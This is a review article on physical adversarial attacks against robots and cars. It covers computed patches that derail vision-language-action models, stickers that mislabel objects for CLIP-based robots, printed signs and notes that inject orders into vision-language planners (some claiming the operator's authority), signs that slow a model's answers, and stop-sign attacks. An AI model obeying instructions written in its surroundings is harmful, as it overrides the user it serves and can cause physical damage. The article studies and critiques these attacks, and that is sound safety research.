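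In simulation, with 1,000 runs for each group of tasks, OpenVLA failed 81% of tasks on average when patches fitted to 30 frames were digitally pasted into the camera images, and 59% when the patches were fitted to 10 frames. These rates include tasks that the arm would have failed anyway, which could be about a quarter of all tasks if OpenVLA performed as it did for Lu and colleagues. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile for the "Long" tasks. OpenVLA failed only 12% of them under an older attack fitted to 10 frames, whereas Lu and colleagues recorded 46% failures without any patch. The comparison between attacks within the 2026 study is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

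Computing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and an attacker would then have to print it, so they would probably have to film one run and attack a later one.

The patches so far mostly look like coloured noise. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe DURA, which produces patches that resemble ordinary pictures and are meant to make the robot perform a movement chosen in advance, such as standing still or moving forward. DURA uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. It adds some noise to an ordinary picture and then has the generator remove it. After each step, DURA adjusts the picture to make the chosen movement more likely, and it keeps blending in the generator's unadjusted version so that the result looks natural.

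DURA's "attack success rate" counts every failed task, whether or not the arm made the movement the attacker chose. Han and colleagues measure control separately, as the share of steps at which the movement matched the chosen one, and describe the results as high. The distinction matters in a home because the attack success rate would count both an arm that freezes and one that pushes the cup off the table simply as failures to bring the cup.

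A patch can also cover the surface of an object, as on the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. *Tex3D* and *UniTexture*, both from 2026, apply this idea to vision-language-action models. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that a texture on a modelled surface keeps the correct perspective as the camera moves, but is tied to the shape for which the attacker computed it. A pattern for a mug cannot simply go on a bottle, whereas a flat sheet can go under either. Other researchers have changed an object's shape so that a robot plans a poor grip, and recognising the object correctly may not help with that.

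### Patches for a model the attacker does not have

For a household robot, much of the practical risk depends on transfer, meaning whether a patch computed on one model also works on another. Lu and colleagues computed patches on OpenVLA and tested them on three other models. The first two are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which some of OpenVLA's developers derived from the original model with an improved training recipe. The third, π0, has a different architecture and training data. Each figure is the share of tasks completed in 400 simulated runs with a digital patch covering about 5% of the image.

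| Target | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from footage of real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patches were very damaging within the OpenVLA family but did little to π0. A random patch might have caused some of π0's 6-point loss, so the effect of the computed pattern itself may be smaller. In the tests on OpenVLA itself, random noise caused a 5-point loss.

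Lu and colleagues explain transfer with an inequality:

‖Δ*g*‖ ≥ *σ* · ‖Δ*z*‖ − *ε*

Here Δ*z* is the change a patch causes in the image vectors of the attacker's model, and Δ*g* is the change in the target's. The inequality assumes that a linear map roughly converts one model's vectors into the other's. A change keeps at least *σ* times its original size when mapped, and *ε* is the upper limit on the part the map misses. A large change in one model therefore forces a change in the other, as long as *σ* is not close to zero.

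As evidence, they report that a linear map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's vectors. That supports the general idea but does not establish the value of *σ*, which depends on the direction that the map shrinks most. The inequality also does not determine how the arm will move, because some changes in the vectors may have no effect on the movement.

The UPA-RFAS paper's own comparisons suggest that the attack depends most on its objective on image vectors. The separate OpenVLA-OFT models still completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack, but 85.75% without that objective. They completed 62.5% without the attention term and 63.5% without the term on the meaning of phrases. With 400 runs for each version, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Patch size had a much clearer effect. The models completed 79.75% of tasks when patches covered 3% of the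 image and 20.75% when they covered 10%.

An attacker could query the target directly instead of relying on transfer. DURA's black-box version submits images to the model, reads the movements it outputs, and uses them to estimate how to alter the picture. In simulation, this reduced the share of tasks OpenVLA completed from 76.5% without a patch to 14%. The white-box version reduced it to zero. Against π0-FAST, a relative of π0, both versions reduced the share from 85.5% to zero.

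Each black-box patch took 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries in total. A robot that processed five images a second would take more than 11 hours to get through them, and the attacker would need exact readings of the robot's planned movements. The method is more realistic against a copy of the model that the attacker can run, or an online service that returns movements, than against a robot in someone else's home.

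Han and colleagues also ran a control in which they added the original picture, before any optimisation, to the scene. This reduced OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 60.5%. An older black-box method, given the same number of queries as DURA, reduced it to 57.7%, only 2.8 percentage points lower than the ordinary picture did. Most of the older method's effect therefore came from putting something new in view.

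### The patch under the cup, and the random patch

Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this point. They designed a patch to go under the object that the robot has to handle, as a place mat lies under a cup. Their five target models were OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and three "world action models", which learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to move. (1X's experiment with generated videos of NEO rests on a related idea.)

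They computed the pattern on only one of the five, a world action model called FastWAM, to which they had full access. The simulated arm had two cameras, one fixed and one on its wrist. At each step the program drew a 25-centimetre square beneath the first object the arm had to move, in the correct perspective for both cameras. It kept the original pixels wherever the object or the arm covered the square. It also varied the square's rotation, brightness and contrast.

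Just before FastWAM produces a sequence of 32 movements, it holds an internal vector for each of them. The program ran the model with and without the square and changed the pattern so that the two sets of vectors drifted apart. It needed no particular wrong movement as its goal, so a single pattern could serve for tasks that require quite different movements. Liu and colleagues measured the drift in two ways and made a patch with each. One measure, *D*_R, counts changes in both the length and the direction of the vectors, and the other, *D*_C, counts direction only:

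*D*_R² = (*ρ* − 1)² + 2*ρ* · *D*_C

where *ρ* is the ratio of the two lengths. The resulting patches performed about equally well, which suggests that a change of direction is enough. Lu and colleagues found something similar: removing their direction term weakened UPA-RFAS more than removing their distance term did.

For the test, the LIBERO simulator rendered the patch as part of the scene, with the same pattern for every task and model. The four other models were not used to compute it. Each model made 400 runs without a patch, 400 with a square of random colours in the same place, and 400 with each computed patch. The table shows results for the patch made with the direction-only measure. The last column is the loss caused by the random patch divided by the loss caused by the computed one.

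| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch | Share of the loss that a random patch also caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% | 19% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% | 25% |

FastWAM's success rate fell from 95.5% to 32.5% with a computed patch, but a square of random colours was enough to cause more than half of that drop. FastWAM apparently has trouble with any unfamiliar surface under the object. In the "Spatial" tasks it completed 55% with the random patch, 49% with one computed patch and 58% with the other. With 100 runs each, these results are no evidence that computing the pattern made any difference in that group.

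LaWAM, by contrast, did almost as well with the random patch as with a bare table, but it lost more than half of its remaining successes with the computed one. The attackers had never used LaWAM, so this is much stronger evidence that the attack transfers to other models than FastWAM's larger total loss is that the white-box attack works.

The two kinds of loss also call for different remedies. A robot that fails because a colourful mat lies under the cup has an ordinary reliability problem, which can arise without an attacker. Training on more varied tablecloths might help with that, but it offers no assurance against a pattern computed to exploit the model.

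The random patch is an imperfect control because fine random noise looks almost grey from a distance, so it may disturb a model less than an ordinary mat with bold shapes would. Some of the loss attributed to the patch's computed design could come from any striking pattern. A stronger test would also include several ordinary mats and printed pictures.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the computed patch to one of three fixed spots on the table, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of its tasks. It completed only 62% with a patch of random colours directly under the object. For the other four models, too, the computed patch did the most damage under the object. One likely reason is that the patch fills more of the wrist camera's image as the arm approaches the object, and the part underneath comes into view when the arm lifts the object.

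Liu and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could choose which object the robot would mishandle. They used six tasks with two objects to move and placed the patch under the second object instead of the first. With the direction-only patch, the five models succeeded in 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, the arm still handled the first object correctly. This suggests a local effect, though the order in which the arm handles the objects contributes to the result, since an arm that starts with the first object has more opportunities to fail later. A clearer test would put the patch under the first object and count how often the arm still handled the second. These runs also had no random-patch control, which would have been especially useful for FastWAM.

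In the transfer tests, all five models worked in the same simulated scenes, with objects in known places, and the program that computed the patch had the camera positions and exact depths. A stranger preparing a mat for an unknown kitchen would have none of this. But once the mat exists, the attacker needs no access to the robot's software and no new computation to move the mat from one cup to another.

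### Printed patches and real arms

Real arms differ from simulated ones in ways that can help the robot. Lu and colleagues point out that smoothed movements and slack in the mechanism can absorb some wrong decisions. The camera image is also more cluttered and blurred than in simulation, and printing and lighting alter the patch.

In the 2024 study, Taowen Wang and colleagues reported a 43% rise in failures in real-world tests, compared with up to 100% in simulation. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a real robot, using a patch computed without access to its model. The supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch* records a failure every time, with the patch in different positions. These runs show that the attack can transfer to real hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often it does, because nine failures in nine runs are compatible with a true failure rate as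 low as about two-thirds.

The best numbers come from Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, who printed their patch as an 18-centimetre square. They mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace of an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, roughly facing the overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. The patch cut its success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle of dressing into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

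A difference this large is not chance. But the team did not test an ordinary sheet on the same support, so some of the difference may not come from the computed pattern. In simulation, an ordinary picture lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16 points, and a random square lowered FastWAM's by 33. The printed patch lowered the arm's by 60 points in one task and 50 in the other, so the pattern probably contributed a good deal, though how much is unknown. The arm also failed 28% and 42% of its attempts with nothing unusual in view, so a household would find such a robot hard to rely on even without a sticker.

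Han and colleagues tested whether a patch could control a robot as well as make it fail. They gave a Franka arm, a common research robot, the task of putting a slice of bread into a basket in view of a fixed camera. The arm stopped when they put a printed DURA patch in front of the camera, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. In another demonstration, the arm moved forward when it should not have. Switching the effect on and off within one run is good evidence that the patch caused it. Showing and removing an ordinary picture of the same size would reveal whether the arm was responding to the computed pattern or to any new object in view. Removing a patch lets the arm continue but does not undo damage it has already done, such as knocking over a cup.

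Liu and colleagues also printed both of their patches and report that each disrupted a real robot, but their measurements of the random patch and of the choice of object come from simulation. The physical tests show that a printed sheet can stop a real arm or spoil its task. They provide much less evidence about whether somebody could prepare such a sheet for a particular home robot without access to its model. A robot that drives around would also see the sheet from many more angles than the fixed cameras used with these arms.

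## Why can ordinary printed words misdirect a robot?

An attacker can write a misleading word with just a pen, whereas designing an adversarial patch requires a computer. The vision-language models in many robots also respond to text in the picture, and an attacker can exploit this in two ways.

In a typographic attack, readable text changes the label that a model gives to an object. A robot may identify a bottle as a cup if a note beside it reads "cup". In a physical prompt injection, the model treats readable text as an instruction from its user. The robot may recognise the cup and the bottle correctly and still choose the bottle because of an order written on a note. Better object recognition would help against typographic attacks but would do little against physical prompt injections.

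### How a word comes to count as evidence

CLIP labels a picture by choosing the phrase whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and this training rewards the image encoder for using anything that predicts the caption, including text in the picture. A photograph of loaves and one of a shop sign may both have the caption "bakery", so the encoder probably learns to treat the written word much like what it names.

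As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose "clock" and "taxi" point in two directions at right angles, and a photograph of a clock has the vector (3, 0). A note with the word "taxi" adds 4 in the second direction. The result is (3, 4), a vector of length 5 that points closer to "taxi" than to "clock".

| | Similarity to "clock" | Similarity to "taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Clock alone | 3/3 = 1 | 0 |
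| Clock with the note | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The picture contains as much evidence of a clock as before, but the label is now "taxi". Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and a word's effect is not simple addition.

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues first described the effect in 2021. They put handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP classified each object as whatever the label named (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*). Later researchers traced this to particular attention heads, components of the encoder's last layers that pass information about text into the vector for the whole image.

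Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. For comparison, the team painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving it blank, to separate the effect of the word from that of the paper. Many patch experiments lack this control.

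Each model had to choose between two labels, the name of the real object and the written word. Across 99 models that match images with phrases, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The team also tested chat models, which write out an answer. The table shows some models of both kinds.

| Model | Blank note | Note with a word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large version from OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
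| SigLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP preferred the written word in about two photographs out of three, whereas random guessing would have picked it in half. One network design scored from 68% to 92%, depending on which collection of captioned pictures its developers trained it on. Errors increased with the size of the note, and using a larger matching model did not reduce them.

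Among chat models, larger size seemed to help. Both LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP encoder from the first row, so the larger language model must have made up for some of the encoder's weakness. But a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion.

### A sticker in a simulated home

A wrong label does harm only if the robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether this happens in HomeRobot, a public benchmark in which a simulated robot must find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down in a given place. Each attempt, or episode, has its own home, object and starting point.

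HomeRobot normally uses a detector called DETIC to find and label objects. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, DETIC is not susceptible to written words because it does not compare images and phrases in a shared space as CLIP does. They therefore added a CLIP stage to represent robots that do rely on such a model, including the research robot TidyBot. They also report that stickers misled EmbCLIP, a navigation system that other researchers had built on CLIP. But their main result comes from a robot they had modified to be susceptible, and it applies to a commercial robot only if the maker uses a similar model to choose objects.

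The modified robot works in five steps:

1. DETIC draws a box around each object, and a depth camera supplies its position.
2. CLIP compares the picture inside each box with the name of the requested object.
3. If the best match scores above 0.28, the program labels that box as the requested object, whatever DETIC called it.
4. The program stores the label in a 3D map of the home, made up of 5-centimetre cubes.
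5. The planner looks up the label in the map, drives to that position and picks up what is there.

Without stickers, the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the object's name scored in the same range as the object, so designers of such a robot could not exclude the sticker by raising the threshold.

The mistake lasts because the program does not recheck a label once it has stored it in the map. In several episodes, a single misreading determined the rest of the task. The robot passed the sticker early, explored for several more seconds and then drove back to the stored position.

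The robot rarely succeeded even without a sticker. It failed to find the object in 860 of the 1,199 episodes, and in another 280 it failed to pick the object up or reach the destination. It completed 10 episodes, and in 49 more it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu restricted the attack to these 59 episodes, because in the others they could not have distinguished the sticker's effect from the robot's own errors.

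In each episode, the researchers placed one sticker with the name of the requested object on a flat surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 episodes, an attack success rate of 67.8%. It delivered the wrong object in 7 of those 40 episodes. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object to the destination but failed to put it down, as it had before with the right object.

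In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong thing the robot picked up was the sticker itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough to its hand and does not model contact, whereas a real gripper might fail to lift a flat piece of paper. In the other three cases, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot took the knife instead. Those three episodes are better evidence of danger to a household than the other 37, but they are only 5% of the 59.

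Iranmanesh and Liu describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, and they did not control the robot's exact path or viewing angle. But they chose unobstructed surfaces at camera height and turned the stickers towards the robot's likely approach, so a carelessly placed sticker would probably succeed less often. They report no test with blank stickers, but the word is still the most likely cause because the robot nearly always went for the sticker itself.

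### When a model takes a sign for an order

Some robots use a vision-language model as a planner that looks at a picture, considers the user's request and writes out what to do. In *CHAI*, a study of such planners, the model is summarised as

*y* = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*) )

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the text of the request. The functions *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ turn them into vectors, which the language model *f*ₗ combines to produce the answer *y*. An order on a sign enters through *I* and the user's order enters through *p*, but both reach the same language model, which its developers trained to follow instructions. Nothing in this structure ensures that the model treats only the user's words as instructions.

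Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that exploit this. In their black-box attack, the attacker can submit pictures to a copy of the model and knows the developer's standing instructions. Another language model proposes short phrases, and a program pastes each phrase into a set of pictures and records how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants. The program sends these results back to the language model to improve its next proposals. A second program then tries combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the most successful ones and generates new combinations similar to them.

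The team tested the finished signs on pictures they had not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a particular car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car deciding how to drive | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

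InternVL, a smaller public model, was wrong fairly often even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 points in the driving task. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign but was much easier to misdirect with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If so, models that read text better could also be easier to misdirect.

The car search is closer to a typographic attack than to an injected order. The sign put a police department's name on an ordinary car, and GPT-4o then reported that it was the police car. Written words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than three points in *SCAM*, but a clock with "taxi" beside it still looks like a clock. A dark saloon could belong to the police, so the text can decide the answer. At home, a wrong label on a jar of white powder might therefore do more harm than one on a banana.

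The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 6% of cases when the team optimised the colours around a poorly chosen word, in 26% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and in 73% with well-chosen words and optimised colours. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, said in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that the team was still trying to understand why the colours matter so much.

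The team also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 93% with a sign at the side. InternVL's rates were 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe. For the runs without an attack, the team removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank sign would have been a better control, although it seems unlikely that one would make a model drive into an obstacle.

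### Signs for a robot whose task is unknown

A visitor who leaves a note in somebody's kitchen may not know what the owner will ask the robot to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, designed signs for this situation that address the model by name. In a small trial, they gave four chat models the same name and showed them a picture containing an order. All four obeyed when the order used their name, two obeyed when it addressed nobody, and none obeyed when it used a different name. Ignoring orders addressed to other names gives a robot little protection, because its own name is often public.

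The team had a language model write 100 candidate signs and kept the one that another vision-language model could transcribe most reliably. They placed it where CLIP's attention was strongest over a series of frames. They tested ten models on answering questions, planning and navigation in a simulated city and simulated homes. In the homes, the attack success rate was 90% to 95% for GPT-4o, 56% to 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 29% to 35% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, possibly because Haiku was worse at reading signs.

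These rates may overstate how often the attacks worked, because an attack counted as successful whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the output, even if the model mentioned the word while declining to obey. The problem is smaller for navigation, where the model had to pick an action from a short list.

The team also tested navigation on a real wheeled vehicle in an office, in other indoor spaces and outdoors. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among six models.

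| Position of the sign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Facing the camera | 67–99% |
| Turned by 45° | 53–82% |
| Turned by 60° | 3–31% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but by their own figures this is not true at 60°. Distance may protect a moving robot less than the table suggests, because a robot that cannot read a sign at five metres may be driving towards it and needs to read it only once to receive the order.

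Signs in Chinese, French or Spanish worked almost as well as English ones on GPT-4o, with success rates of 87% to 88% compared with 95%. On GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, the rate dropped from 98% for English signs to between 19% and 24% for the others. A foreign language can help an attacker because people in the house may not understand the sign.

### What the note says, and which model reads it

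The closest of these experiments to housework is a sorting task at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, set up a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. A camera above the table photographed the scene with a printed note just below the baskets, and three models each had to name an item to pick up and a basket to put it in. The robot arm at the table never moved, so the study measures the models' plans and does not show how many of them an arm would have carried out.

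The team wrote 20 misleading notes, five of each of four kinds, plus a neutral one that wished the reader a nice day. They combined the 21 notes with three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the user's command, and ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials. They set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so the ten repeats add little, and the evidence is closer to 567 separate tests.

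The misleading notes worked about equally well on Gemini 2.5 Flash (29.4% of trials) and GPT-4o (27.0%), but they rarely worked on Qwen3-VL-32B (5.0%). With the neutral note, no model made an error that counted as a successful attack, so the note's wording caused the successful attacks, not the presence of a piece of paper. The ranges in the table cover the three phrasings of the user's command.

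| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a place or basket a general label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stated a different sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claimed to come from an authority, such as the operator | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradicted the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

The labels may have failed partly because every note lay in the same spot below the row, where it did not clearly belong to one basket. With only five notes of each kind, the other percentages depend heavily on individual notes. A rate of 80% could mean that four notes always worked and one never did.

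Notes misled Gemini more often when the user's command was more detailed. Their overall success rate was 21% when the user simply asked for a fruit in the blue basket, and 41% when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes with a different rule succeeded only in the second case. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace.

The models also differed in which notes worked on them. A note that told the robot to pick up a different item succeeded every time on Gemini under two of the three commands, and never on GPT-4o or Qwen. Two notes worked fairly often on all three models. One claimed the operator's authority and had an average success rate of 80%, and the other ruled out the correct basket and averaged 67%. Someone writing a note for an unknown robot would do best with one of these two kinds, but could not count on it working.

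In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. The explanations show that the models had read the note, but they are weaker evidence of how the models decided, because the required format had the models choose the item and basket before explaining.

They attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to inattention, because its explanations usually didn't mention the note. Their percentages suggest that Qwen also rejected most of the notes it did take into account. In trials where the explanation mentioned the note, Qwen complied about 21% of the time, compared with about 58% for Gemini and about 77% for GPT-4o.

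The models in these three studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The models tested all answer in text, and none of the studies tested whether a vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA, which outputs movements, would follow a written instruction. Makers can reduce the risk by weakening a model's response to text in the scene, but a robot that ignores all text cannot read the label on a medicine bottle.

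### Signs that make a robot slow

A sign can also delay a robot without changing its decision, by making its language model deliberate at length before the robot acts. The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to their number. At 20 tokens a second, a 60-token answer takes 3 seconds and a 420-token answer takes 21.

Most text does not make a robot's model give a longer answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, began with sentences of five kinds, including calculations, moral dilemmas and demands for a detailed explanation. They pasted each into a picture and compared the length of the model's answer with and without it. A program then recombined parts of the most effective sentences over many rounds. To save time, it judged most candidates by the first 32 tokens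 of the answer, because certain words there indicated that a long answer would follow.

The largest delay in their tests was 6.96 times the normal response time, on pictures of roads. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* points out that this figure comes from Gemma3, a close relative of the model the team used to develop the signs. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, which are less closely related, took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as usual. These smaller slowdowns are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

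Qiang Han and colleagues also printed a sign on an A3 sheet and put it in front of a small robot's camera. One model took up to 4.74 times as long as normal, and the others took roughly twice as long, according to Help Net Security. The robot stood still throughout, so the test showed a delay but no accident.

How much harm a sign can do by slowing the model depends on which decisions wait for the model. A late cup of tea is a nuisance, but a slow reaction to a child in the robot's path could injure somebody. The stop command in *VoiceGuard* bypasses the language model, so the sign would not slow it. OpenVLA has no written deliberation to prolong. For robots that do deliberate in writing, a limit on the length of the answer and a safe default action when time runs out would remove most of the problem.

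## How well do stickers work outside the laboratory?

A written word keeps its effect as long as a model can read it. The signs that misdirected a small robotic car worked in varying light, according to UC Santa Cruz. A computed patch is easier to disrupt because its effect depends on the arrangement of many coloured pixels. Printing changes the colours, lamps add a tint or glare, and the camera blurs and compresses the image. As the robot moves, the sticker's size and angle in the image change, and a chair may hide part of it.

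### Size, angle and light

Schack and colleagues tested several of these disturbances one at a time. They used a webcam to film a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors, with YOLOv3 as the detector. They made the patch with Lee and Kolter's method, which aims to make a detector miss everything in view, and printed it on ordinary paper. They also pasted the same patch into the image digitally and simulated each disturbance in software.

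| What changed | Effect of the printed patch | Effect of the digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grew with the patch | Same trend, but stronger |
| Tilt away from the camera | Lasted up to about 40° | Same limit, but stronger |
| Rotation, like a picture hanging crooked | Disappeared beyond about 20° | Same limit, but stronger |
| Brighter light | Disappeared once the image was overexposed | Hardly changed |
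| Dimmer light | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Coloured light | Disappeared under blue to magenta light | Weakened slightly under blue-green light |

Digital tests predicted the effects of size and angle fairly well but the effects of light poorly. A camera records brightness only up to a maximum, so in an overexposed image different pale colours all become white and the sticker's pattern loses contrast. Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure time to cause overexposure. A robot with automatic exposure would usually compensate, but sunlight from a window can still overexpose one part of a room. Glare on a glossy sticker would probably have a similar effect.

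Coloured light is harder to imitate because ink can reflect only the light that reaches it. Under a blue lamp, red ink and black ink both look dark. The team trained a small neural network to find the digital adjustment that best matched a picture taken under a coloured lamp. The patch reduced the detector's score to 14 out of 100 with the digital adjustment, but the score was 40 under the real lamp. This is the "64% discrepancy" in the paper's abstract, which is the relative difference between two scores in one lighting condition. Typical differences may be smaller. Violet lighting is rare in kitchens, so overexposure is probably the more common obstacle at home.

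The blur tests were only digital. The patch had no effect on heavily smoothed images and started to work only once the image contained enough detail. Reducing the number of colours did much less to protect the detector. A smudged lens or a fast-moving camera may therefore disable a patch, but blur also makes real objects harder to find.

By default, the patch was a quarter as wide as the image. A square of that width covers about 11% of a standard webcam image, which is large for a sticker meant to go unnoticed. Even at that size, the tennis racket was hard to hide. Schack and colleagues suspect this is because rackets are rare in the training photographs, which include about 5,000 rackets, 25,000 cups and more than 250,000 people. But Lee and Kolter found that people, the most common category, were the hardest to hide, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

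The limit on rotation matters more for a sheet on a table than for a poster. A robot driving on a level floor sees a wall poster upright, but a sheet on a table turns in the image as the robot drives around it. A tolerance of 20° either way covers only a ninth of the directions from which the robot might see the sheet. An attacker could compute a patch for all rotations, but it would probably be weaker at each one.

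### The dispute over stop signs

The scene in this experiment did not move. Researchers had already argued in 2017 and 2018 about whether a moving camera stops a patch from working. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues objected that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. A pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next, and the car needs only some good frames to recognise the sign.

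Lu and colleagues also objected to the choice of model. The classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign and rescaled, which removed much of the variation in size. A car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. When they showed the altered signs to two standard detectors, both still found a stop sign.

Eykholt and colleagues replied with new stickers designed to stop a detector from seeing the stop sign. The stickers hid the sign from that detector 63.5% of the time, and from a different one 18.9% of the time. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, describes the same shift in the wider field, from attacks on classifiers to attacks that hide signs from detectors.

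The reply answered the objection about detectors but only partly answered the one about movement. Stickers could work while the camera moved, but the detector they were designed to fool still found the sign more than a third of the time. Whether that is enough for a car to stop depends on how its software handles a series of frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a 2019 paper, reported that printed signs made without access to the software consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, though a result from one system is weak evidence about others on the market.

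### Thirty attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four recent cars that they had borrowed or rented. All four were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. The researchers reproduced three published attack methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each with two public detectors. They had no access to the cars' own software.

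The researchers drove each car across the roof of a car park in afternoon sun, at 5 miles an hour, towards a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when its driver needed it. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign, so there were five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested six attacks on each pair and ran every attack three times.

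| Car and sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared | Attacks that worked, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 |

Two of the 30 attacks succeeded in all three runs, and the rest failed every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed in every run, although its developers had reported a success against a commercial car. One of the two successful attacks used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had the lowest published rate.

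Each combination was tested only three times, so one that succeeded every time could have a true success rate as low as about 30%, and one that failed every time could have a rate as high as about 70%. The low overall rate is much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

### Why remembering a sign matters

The second column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Ningfei Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a record of the object for no more than three seconds after it disappears from view.

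This kind of memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to detect something before it passes, and a sticker fools it at each one with probability *p*. If the chances are independent,

probability of hiding a real sign = *pⁿ*

probability of inventing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

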